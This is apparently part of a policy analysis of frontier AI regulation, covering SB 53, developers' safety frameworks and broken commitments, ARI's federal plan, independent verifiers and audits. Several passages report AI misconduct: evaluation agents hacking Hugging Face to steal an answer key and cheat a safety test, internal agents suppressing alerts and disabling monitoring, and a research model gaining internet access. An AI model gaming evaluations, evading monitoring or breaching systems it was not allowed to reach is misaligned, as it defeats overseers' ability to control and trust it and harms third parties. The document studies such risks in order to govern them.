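This is a good argument against applying expensive duties to everyone, but it doesn't show that developers should write their own rules. A legislature could set binding standards and exempt smaller companies, as SB 53 exempts them from its framework duty. Few companies that can afford to train a frontier model are small in the ordinary sense anyway.

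The three business groups also objected to SB 53's exemption for small companies. They said that a small company could build a dangerous model, as they believed DeepSeek had shown, and wanted the bill to focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size. They may be right about the danger, and exempting small companies will miss some risky models, but covering them will cost them money. CSIS raises a related concern that if the law also puts heavy duties on outside evaluators, many of whom are independent researchers, some may stop doing the work.

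### The case for no new rules

The Business Software Alliance used several of these arguments without accepting a legal duty to publish. In 2024 it asked California to "encourage" good practice instead of passing SB 1047's requirements. A year later it called SB 53 "extremely prescriptive", although that bill let developers decide most of the content of their safety rules. By July 2026 its position had shifted somewhat, and it told the Senate Commerce Committee that narrow rules might be appropriate for frontier models that pose material national security risks, including advanced cyberattacks (Business Software Alliance, 2026). It still opposed routine reporting to regulators.

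Some market-oriented think tanks argue that frontier models need no new rules. A developer could then abandon its safety framework altogether, which it could not do under a law like SB 53 that relies on self-specification. This position extends Thierer's argument that existing law can deal with the harms from AI. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital, prosecutors could charge the criminal, and the hospital might sue the developer for negligence. These think tanks argue that new rules would certainly impose costs now, to prevent catastrophes that may never happen.

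The case for letting developers write their own safety rules is stronger than its critics usually admit. Negligence law adapts to new technology without new legislation because, as Pensyl told the Illinois subcommittee, the test is whether someone took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Companies sometimes restrain themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The federal government also has some powers already. In June 2026 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

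Some critics of state AI laws don't go this far. Thierer himself wanted federal bodies to oversee the safety of frontier models. Frazier (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Texas who testified alongside him, wanted states to regulate how people use AI and Congress to govern how companies develop frontier models. He told the House subcommittee that AI had already lowered the barriers to making biological weapons.

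Frazier's main objection to state rules was that each state's requirements would call for a differently trained model, and no laboratory could afford 50 training runs. This is a serious problem for rules about training, but it hardly applies to a duty to publish a framework, which a company can meet without retraining anything.

Kak's objection that lawsuits come too late for irreversible harms is strongest for a catastrophe, where the damage could also exceed what any company can pay. Export controls limit who may use a model but don't require it to be safe. Officials also need to know about a danger before they can use their existing powers, and Hadfield notes that most of what governments know about frontier models is what companies have volunteered.

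## Have developers kept the rules they wrote?

Both sides of the dispute over self-specification cite developers' past behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety commitments or found ways around them. People who trust developers more can point to models that companies delayed or withheld. These events happened, but few are clear cases of a company breaking a written rule or keeping one it would rather have dropped.

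### Scorecards

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test models for dangerous capabilities and protect model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them using what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest together.

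The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but many passed only because they made no such products. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The worst result was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.)

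A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so the company may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own documents and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

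The scores are therefore better evidence of how much companies disclosed than of how well they behaved. They also don't show what the companies would have done without the promises. But they do support a legal duty to publish, because even companies that had made high-profile promises to the White House often published too little for the public to check whether they had kept them.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 are easier to check, because the signatories agreed to publish a safety framework. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. Only 12 companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation group METR, which had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. At least eight of the 20 signatories had therefore not published one.

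The published frameworks also differ in how much they commit companies to do. Nine of the 12 set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight include conditions under which the company would stop developing a model. The other four companies made no promise to stop development that they could break, so simply counting broken promises would make companies with vaguer frameworks look more reliable.

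The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, judges the content of the promises as well. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework and OpenAI for strong external testing. It also asks Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" and to replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Such an index is useful for comparing companies, but a low mark may mean only that a company never promised what the institute wants.

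### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to apply specified safeguards or pause development if a model reached a given level of capability. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the promise to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports two explanations from inside Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A test result could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on, so the people interpreting the tests had a strong reason to find a model below the threshold. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, the company's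 chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

A rule that bound every developer would largely answer Kaplan's objection, at least within the country that passed it, but not Karnofsky's, because a company that tests its own models would still lose money by reporting a dangerous result. Anthropic dealt with that pressure by softening the consequence of such a result. A legislature could instead give the testing to someone else.

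The change probably did not break the policy itself, because all 12 frameworks in METR's review, including an earlier version of Anthropic's, allow for updates. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks, although Anthropic could still keep that pledge in practice.

SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from weakening its best-known safety promise either, although the law was already in force. Just before it took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, California can hold Anthropic only to the weaker document. Anthropic had warned of this kind of backsliding in its letter supporting SB 53, five months before it weakened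 the promise.

Gallagher's article presents the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that looks for broken safety promises and has accused several developers of breaking theirs. The article makes the case against the developers but includes their replies.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

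OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it was confident it had complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

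OpenAI's defence has a weakness even if it reads the rule correctly. The company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so its claim to have followed the rule depends on substitute tests.

However, OpenAI had rated the model "High" as a precaution. The model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. If a cautious rating can lead to a legal complaint, other developers may be slower to give one. Karnofsky described much the same pressure at Anthropic, where it came from the company's own policy rather than the law.

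The second accusation came in September and is easier to check. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it designated under SB 53. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview and then in full, and GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the published safety reports for these models contained no tiers.

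OpenAI had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework instead. It told Fortune that this framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer one explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

This reply does not fully answer the complaint, because the two documents cover different risks. The Midas Project points out that the older one, the Preparedness Framework, has no assessment for loss of control. The framework also sets far higher thresholds for harm than SB 53 does. OpenAI defines severe harm in it as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

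Anyone can see that the safety reports omit the tiers. The reports don't show whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately, and a court would have to decide whether the framework required it to publish them. Even if OpenAI lost on all three releases, the maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million. Gallagher puts the company's valuation at $730 billion.

### Google and xAI

The clearest breach Gallagher describes is by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

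Outsiders could catch this one because xAI had committed to a number. That supports the Future of Life Institute's request for numerical thresholds, but developers can also treat a number as a target. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it is a rate of lying. xAI's rule is weak, since a model that lies in almost half of the test cases would comply with it.

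Google's case is less clear. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied. It then said that additional evaluations had confirmed the update was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model. Google may well have done the tests it promised, but the only public evidence was a spokesperson's statement.

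### What California did

In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. The office took public action only after a more serious event in July. According to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026), 700 of OpenAI's evaluation agents, acting without human direction, compromised the company's own systems and broke into Hugging Face. In a letter to OpenAI on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead, a group of state attorneys general said the intrusion was an attempt to steal an answer key and cheat on a safety evaluation (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

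California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its law on frontier models (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

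California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his announcement of the suit, accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public.

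The suit relies on much older laws. Lecher reports a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports a second claim, that OpenAI is a public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, so a claim under it could in principle include a breach of SB 53, but neither article mentions such a breach. Bonta wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident.

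The lawsuit gives some support to Thierer's view that existing law can deal with harms from AI, because it addresses an incident that the new law missed. It also illustrates Kak's objection to relying on lawsuits, because Bonta filed almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and the court has not yet decided whether he is right.

### Pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their work in the second half of 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it worked on stronger safeguards. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

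Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

These decisions are good evidence that developers sometimes accept delay for safety, but weaker evidence that they keep their rules. OpenAI's pauses followed containment failures, when continuing would have been hard to defend. Nine months before Anthropic announced its delay, it had removed its promise to pause, so no commitment required the delay, and Anthropic can end it when it likes. The delay in training may also have little effect. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous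 capabilities by a median of two to three days.

A company may also hold back a model because the government asked it to. ARI notes that in June, when the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models, it also asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 for a time. Anyone who cites a late release as proof of self-restraint should check whether someone outside the company requested the delay.

### What outside evaluators found

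Both companies have also given outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, shows why such access matters. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident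 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A developer's supporter could accurately cite this review to show that independent experts agreed the risk was low, while a critic could cite the same experts' finding that the company's evidence was inadequate. The critic's point is more relevant to a law meant to last, because a reassurance that depends on models' limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model.

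METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scorecard based on published documents can therefore rate a company too high, or too low, as Wang and colleagues may have done where companies kept good practices private.

Monitoring has failed at OpenAI too. The Associated Press reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer can follow its framework and still have safeguards that do not work, so evidence of compliance does not show whether the framework is adequate.

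### What a broken promise proves

The record does not fully support Gallagher's conclusion that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". OpenAI's tiers cover some cyber risks that SB 53 leaves out, and Anthropic's framework was still detailed enough after the February revision for the Future of Life Institute to praise it. The record is also incomplete, because the Midas Project looks for violations but nobody lists the times a developer quietly stopped a release because of its framework. We therefore cannot tell how often developers keep their rules when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

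The record is good evidence that a promise is unreliable when the company that made it also interprets it, tests whether it is kept and can rewrite it. To show that a government standard would have worked better, a witness would need evidence about governments, such as whether an agency would set sensible thresholds, test models competently and act when a large company objected. SB 53, a government rule, did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

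The cases also call for different remedies. If xAI broke a clear rule, the problem is enforcement, and a larger penalty might be enough. OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex needed someone neutral to interpret the wording before the release. Google could have answered its critics by publishing its tests. Only Anthropic's revision directly concerns the content of the rules, because enforcement could not have preserved a promise the company was free to delete.

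ARI treats all of this as one pattern in its sentence about the three leading developers. Further down the same page, it writes more carefully that developers have "allegedly reinterpreted" some of their requirements. A legislator who hears the shorter version could ask which company broke which rule, and whether the company had the right to change it.

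## What is the case for binding rules, and who would check compliance?

On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking that government, not AI companies, set enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. ARI (2026) signed and published the letter. The other signatories included AI safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. Five people signed as individuals, including Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier models. Senators were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks at the time, but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

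### The letter's argument

The letter is short and has no footnotes. Its case for government standards depends on four premises:

1. The most advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe.
2. The public and lawmakers cannot see what these systems can do, or whether companies keep their safety commitments.
3. Companies have shown that the public cannot trust them to set safety rules.
4. Government would set and enforce better rules than companies do.

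The signatories never actually state that government would do better, but their conclusion doesn't follow without it.

As evidence of the danger, they cite the summer's incidents involving AI agents and the accounts of whistleblowers, but they name no incident or whistleblower. They say it "should now be clear" that the risks are catastrophic and "plausibly existential". The incidents presumably include the Hugging Face break-in, which was far from a catastrophe. One whistleblower is probably Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) quotes his statement that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. That is better evidence of worry than of the actual risk, but a serious possibility of catastrophe could justify a law if the law's costs were modest.

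The signatories exaggerate when they say that nobody outside the companies has "any meaningful insight" into the models. Three states require developers to publish safety frameworks, and companies publish many of their test results. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) make the narrower, more defensible claim that the public knows about the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to disclose them. California's view that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's reporting duty supports this claim. But this is an argument for wider reporting duties and inspectors, not for binding safety standards, because a government could learn everything about a model and still let the company decide how safe it should be.

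The letter says that companies have broken the public's trust "time and again". Their record is more mixed than that, but the case for government standards doesn't depend on companies acting in bad faith. A developer profits from releasing early, while most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people, so even an honest company has a reason to accept more risk than the public would.

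The weakest part of the argument is its unstated assumption that government could check compliance. The letter doesn't name an agency, describe a standard or explain where officials would find the expertise. Enforcement would also depend on who is in office. Two days before the letter, President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, so his officials might make little use of new ones.

The signatories also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to remain free to set stricter rules than the federal ones.

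### What ARI would require

ARI had already published a much more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. SB 53 uses a revenue threshold instead of a spending threshold, so a well-funded company with few customers could escape that law's framework duty but not ARI's. The regulator would review the computing threshold regularly, because more efficient methods may produce equally capable models with less computation, and would eventually switch to a definition based on what a model can do.

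The plan also covers models that a developer uses only internally. This matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, not after a public release.

Each developer would still write its own safety framework, which would have to address five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research and development
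- harmful manipulation, including large influence operations
- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control

For each risk, the developer must explain how it tests its models and why those tests are good enough. It must set thresholds in terms of a model's behaviour or test results, which would leave less room for the "holistic judgment" that OpenAI reserves for itself. It must also specify when it would notify the federal government, and name an officer responsible for the framework. The regulator could add risks to the list but not remove any, because Congress would write the original five into the statute.

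The regulator would then set minimum standards for every framework and update them on a fixed cycle, though ARI doesn't say how long the cycle should be. It would consider companies' practices, independent research, inspection findings and analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, but it alone would make the final decision. The proposal is milder than the letter's language suggests, because companies would still write their own rules and the government would decide whether those rules were good enough.

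Under ARI's proposal, the minimum could rise but never fall, to prevent a developer from weakening its commitments as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The regulator could replace a technical requirement if research found a better method, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. This is sensible in principle but difficult to apply, because there is no agreed way to measure a margin of safety. If a required test turned out to be useless, the regulator would have to show that dropping it made nobody less safe, and a cautious official might keep it instead.

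A developer that proves a stronger safeguard works could also prompt the regulator to require it of everyone. A company that already used the safeguard might welcome this, since its rivals would have to pay for it too, but a company that found it expensive would have a reason not to show that it works.

### Compliance and adequacy

ARI separates two questions an inspector might ask: whether a developer follows its framework (compliance) and whether the framework is good enough (adequacy). In ARI's plan, a framework is good enough if it meets the federal minimum.

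xAI's 50% limit on lying by its models shows the difference between checking compliance and checking adequacy. A model that lied in 49% of test cases would comply with the company's rule. An inspector checking adequacy would compare the rule itself with the federal minimum standard. If that standard allowed lying in at most 10% of cases, xAI would have to change its framework, even if it had followed the old one faithfully.

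ARI would eventually let private bodies check compliance, because that means comparing a company's conduct with a published document. It would never let them judge adequacy, because that judgment affects what the government requires next. The two questions are harder to separate when a framework is vague. If a developer promises "sufficient" testing, whoever checks compliance has to decide what is sufficient. ARI's requirement for measurable thresholds would reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

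One group of government examiners would test the models, and another would watch how each developer operates, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks. ARI wants both because each can catch something the other would miss. Testing may reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection may reveal that the company never ran the test. Companies would also have to report safety incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. A report from a company or a whistleblower could lead to an extra examination.

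Independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check developers with government approval, would enter in three phases. At first the government would conduct every examination, because ARI sees no healthy market of IVOs. In the second phase, the government and one IVO would both examine each developer for each kind of risk, and the developer would choose the IVO. In the final phase, two IVOs would do most of the compliance work, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

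The regulator would have to certify that enough qualified IVOs existed for a particular risk before moving that risk to the next phase. Cyber risk could therefore reach the final phase while loss of control remained in the first. The government would always conduct some examinations itself so that its staff kept their skills and could check the IVOs' work. ARI proposes using IVOs because the number of examinations may exceed what government staff can handle, not because private examiners would be better. If a market for IVOs never develops, the government would continue to conduct the examinations.

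### Disclosures and emergency orders

ARI treats the automation of AI research differently from the other four risks because it could make all of them grow faster. If AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, a model could become dangerous before the regulator updates its standards. Human oversight may also weaken as more of the work is automated.

Under ARI's proposal, developers would report to the government every quarter on how much of their research AI does, and would report any major change within four business days of discovering it. ARI borrowed this schedule from the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main figures would be ones an inspector can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews. Companies' own estimates of hours saved would only supplement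 these figures.

A high review rate can be misleading if one person approves thousands of outputs a day, so ARI would also ask whether reviewers have the time and information to assess the outputs and can intervene before the company uses them. Most of the filings would be confidential, but the public would get summaries about safety and oversight, and an annual report that combines all the companies' figures.

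For dangers that the standards did not anticipate, senior officials named in the law could order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model. The developer would have to stop at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court decided, though only for a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that is present or imminent. Either side could appeal.

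ARI's plan could give developers more protection than they have now. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Gillian Hadfield noted Anthropic's complaint that officials had shown almost none of their evidence when they restricted its Fable model in June. Under the plan, officials would have had to give a judge evidence to keep a similar order in force for more than three days.

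A less prominent provision is harder on developers. ARI says a developer should halt during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, but sets no time limit. A cautious regulator could therefore stop a model for months by disputing a safeguard, without meeting the standard of evidence for an emergency order. A bill based on the plan would need a deadline and a right of appeal here too.

ARI would leave state laws mostly intact. A company that met a federal requirement would satisfy a state one only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. Compliance would not protect anyone from a lawsuit. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

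### Private verifiers and deep audits

Fathom, a nonprofit, wants private verifiers to do more than ARI would allow. Fathom (2025) proposed these verifiers, which it called "Multi-Stakeholder Regulatory Organizations", in a letter for the record of the May 2025 House hearing at which Kak and Thierer testified. Fathom told the committee that it depended on philanthropists and took no corporate donations.

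Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes how the voluntary version would work. A state decides what outcomes it wants, such as a low risk of a particular harm. It then licenses IVOs, which write the technical criteria and test any model whose developer volunteers. A model that passes receives a seal of approval, and the state may give its developer some protection from lawsuits. An IVO can withdraw the seal if the model stops meeting the criteria, and an IVO that loses its independence from the industry loses its licence.

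By June 2026, Fathom had concluded that a voluntary scheme was not enough for the gravest dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for mandatory verification of these risks but would keep participation voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. Fathom also wants IVOs to test the models themselves as well as check a company's paperwork.

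The main difference from ARI's plan is who judges adequacy. If the government's target is precise, an IVO only has to measure whether a model meets it. But Fathom has praised a House bill whose public standard is "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Unless officials define that standard further, the IVO will decide what counts as adequate, which is the judgement ARI would never delegate. Hadfield, who helped develop the IVO model, answers that CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk, with help from security agencies and outside experts. That would make the difference between the two plans much smaller.

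*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how thorough outside audits should be. It calls for auditors to verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors might need to interview staff and have access to a model's internal workings, its training process and the company's records. They would examine the whole organisation, because a well-tested model can still be dangerous if the company secures it poorly or ignores the test results.

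The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, auditors have more access to private information and look at the company more broadly, and Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper says neither of the upper two levels is feasible yet. The signatories of the September letter asked for mandatory, independent audits, but such an audit could still rely mostly on the company's word, so the senators who received the letter would need to ask which level the signatories had in mind.

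The paper also warns that a finding can go out of date within days because companies keep changing their models. It recommends that each finding expire automatically when the conditions behind it no longer hold. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and return after a new release or a serious incident.

| Question | ARI | Fathom, for catastrophic risks | Brundage and colleagues |
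|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | A federal regulator | Government sets outcomes and IVOs write technical criteria | Auditors use company policies, the law and best practice |
| Who checks? | Government, joined later by IVOs | Licensed IVOs | Private auditors |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | Yes | The paper relies largely on incentives such as government contracts and insurance |
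| Who oversees the checkers? | The regulator | The government body that licenses them | A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards need government approval |

These approaches could fit together. For instance, ARI's examiners could use the four levels to describe how much confidence their findings deserve. The paper's nearly 50 authors include Bri Treece of Fathom, Girish Sastry (who signed the September letter) and a researcher at the market-oriented Abundance Institute. The paper states that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim, so the list is better evidence of wide interest in audits than of agreement about the law.

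### When a developer picks its own verifier

Suppose a developer can choose between two licensed verifiers. One takes three months and might delay a release, while the other takes three weeks and rarely finds a problem. If both certificates have the same legal effect, the developer has a strong commercial reason to choose the quicker one. The stricter verifier loses business and must relax its checks or close, so standards can fall even if no one takes a bribe.

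AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies a conflict of interest as a key flaw in the leading proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), because developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. Fathom expects competition to produce a "race to the top", because customers will prefer models with a trusted seal. That could happen with a chatbot for schools, because the schools buying it would suffer if it failed and might learn which verifiers are strict. It is less likely with catastrophic risk, because most victims would never have bought the model.

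ARI would send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, so no developer could withhold payment from a strict verifier. But a developer that chooses its own verifier could still replace a strict one at the next opportunity, so the verifier that the government assigns in the final phase is the more important safeguard. If the assigned verifier and the developer's chosen one reached very different conclusions, the regulator would investigate.

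ARI would also cap the share of its revenue that a verifier may earn from one developer. The small number of developers limits how low this cap can be. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A verifier with no other income would earn at least 20% of its revenue from one laboratory even if it worked for all five, so it could not meet a lower cap. If it worked for only two, one of them would supply at least half its revenue.

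The AI Frontiers essay argues instead for requiring developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that approved a dangerous model could lose its own money, so it has a better reason to be strict than a verifier does. Insurance should work well for harms common enough for insurers to learn from. It would be less reliable for a catastrophe, because the losses could exceed what an insurer can pay and there are no past claims to guide the price.

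Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, asks why Congress should create a private market for assessments at all. Governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too much work, but there are only five laboratories to assess. Government assessors would not depend on developers for their income, and could more easily get access to the classified information that some tests need.

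Hadfield replies that adequate tests do not exist yet. The best independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. She thinks licensing verifiers would attract the money and talent to develop the science behind such tests. That science is needed, but a market with five customers may not attract much investment, and the government could instead fund the research through grants. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part of its scheme better than the mandatory part.

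### A duty of care

Congress could also impose a duty of care without writing detailed standards. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and a regulator or court decides what is reasonable. Negligence law already works this way, but courts usually apply it after someone has been harmed. A statute could let officials enforce the duty earlier.

In September, Senate negotiators were considering binding rules for AI companies. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the version she described three days later, the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test a product. Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

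If a developer released a model that helped someone attack a hospital, a court might ask whether the developer could have foreseen the attack, what a better safeguard would have cost and whether other developers used it. The legislature would not have to predict the attack or name the safeguard. A developer could not escape liability by writing a weak framework and following it.

The same flexibility makes the duty uncertain, so a developer may not know in advance how much testing is enough, and a regulator may hesitate to act. If a court treats common industry practice as reasonable, the companies will collectively set the standard again. ARI tries to prevent this by telling its regulator to use independent judgement rather than just average what companies do.

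Khan makes a related criticism of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, which would preserve companies' liability for severe harms but does not define the standard of care. She wants a law to specify who can sue, and whether following the official framework protects a company or only counts as evidence that it was careful. Those details would also determine whether a duty of care satisfied the September letter. Government sets the standard if officials define "reasonable", but companies come close to setting their own if officials only collect each company's account of its precautions.

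The main fight in the Senate talks was over who would run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them.

### Can government write and enforce the rules?

Khan's main objection is that a duty to monitor something cannot bind anyone until there is a way to measure it. OpenAI's proposal would require tests for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, but nobody has agreed on how to measure either. Even tests for cyber and biological risks lack accepted methods. Khan was writing about OpenAI's plan, but two of ARI's five risks, autonomy and automated research, have the same problem.

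ARI's best reply is that officials can already check how much computing power a company devotes to autonomous research, whether it ran the tests it promised and whether a person reviewed the results. This information would show whether anyone was watching for loss of control, though not how close a model is to it. The objection may justify delaying a numerical limit on loss of control, but it hardly justifies delaying the kind of process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend.

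Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and Khan notes that four years later officials had still not decided which incidents it covers. AI rules could face the same delay over the meaning of a "critical safety incident".

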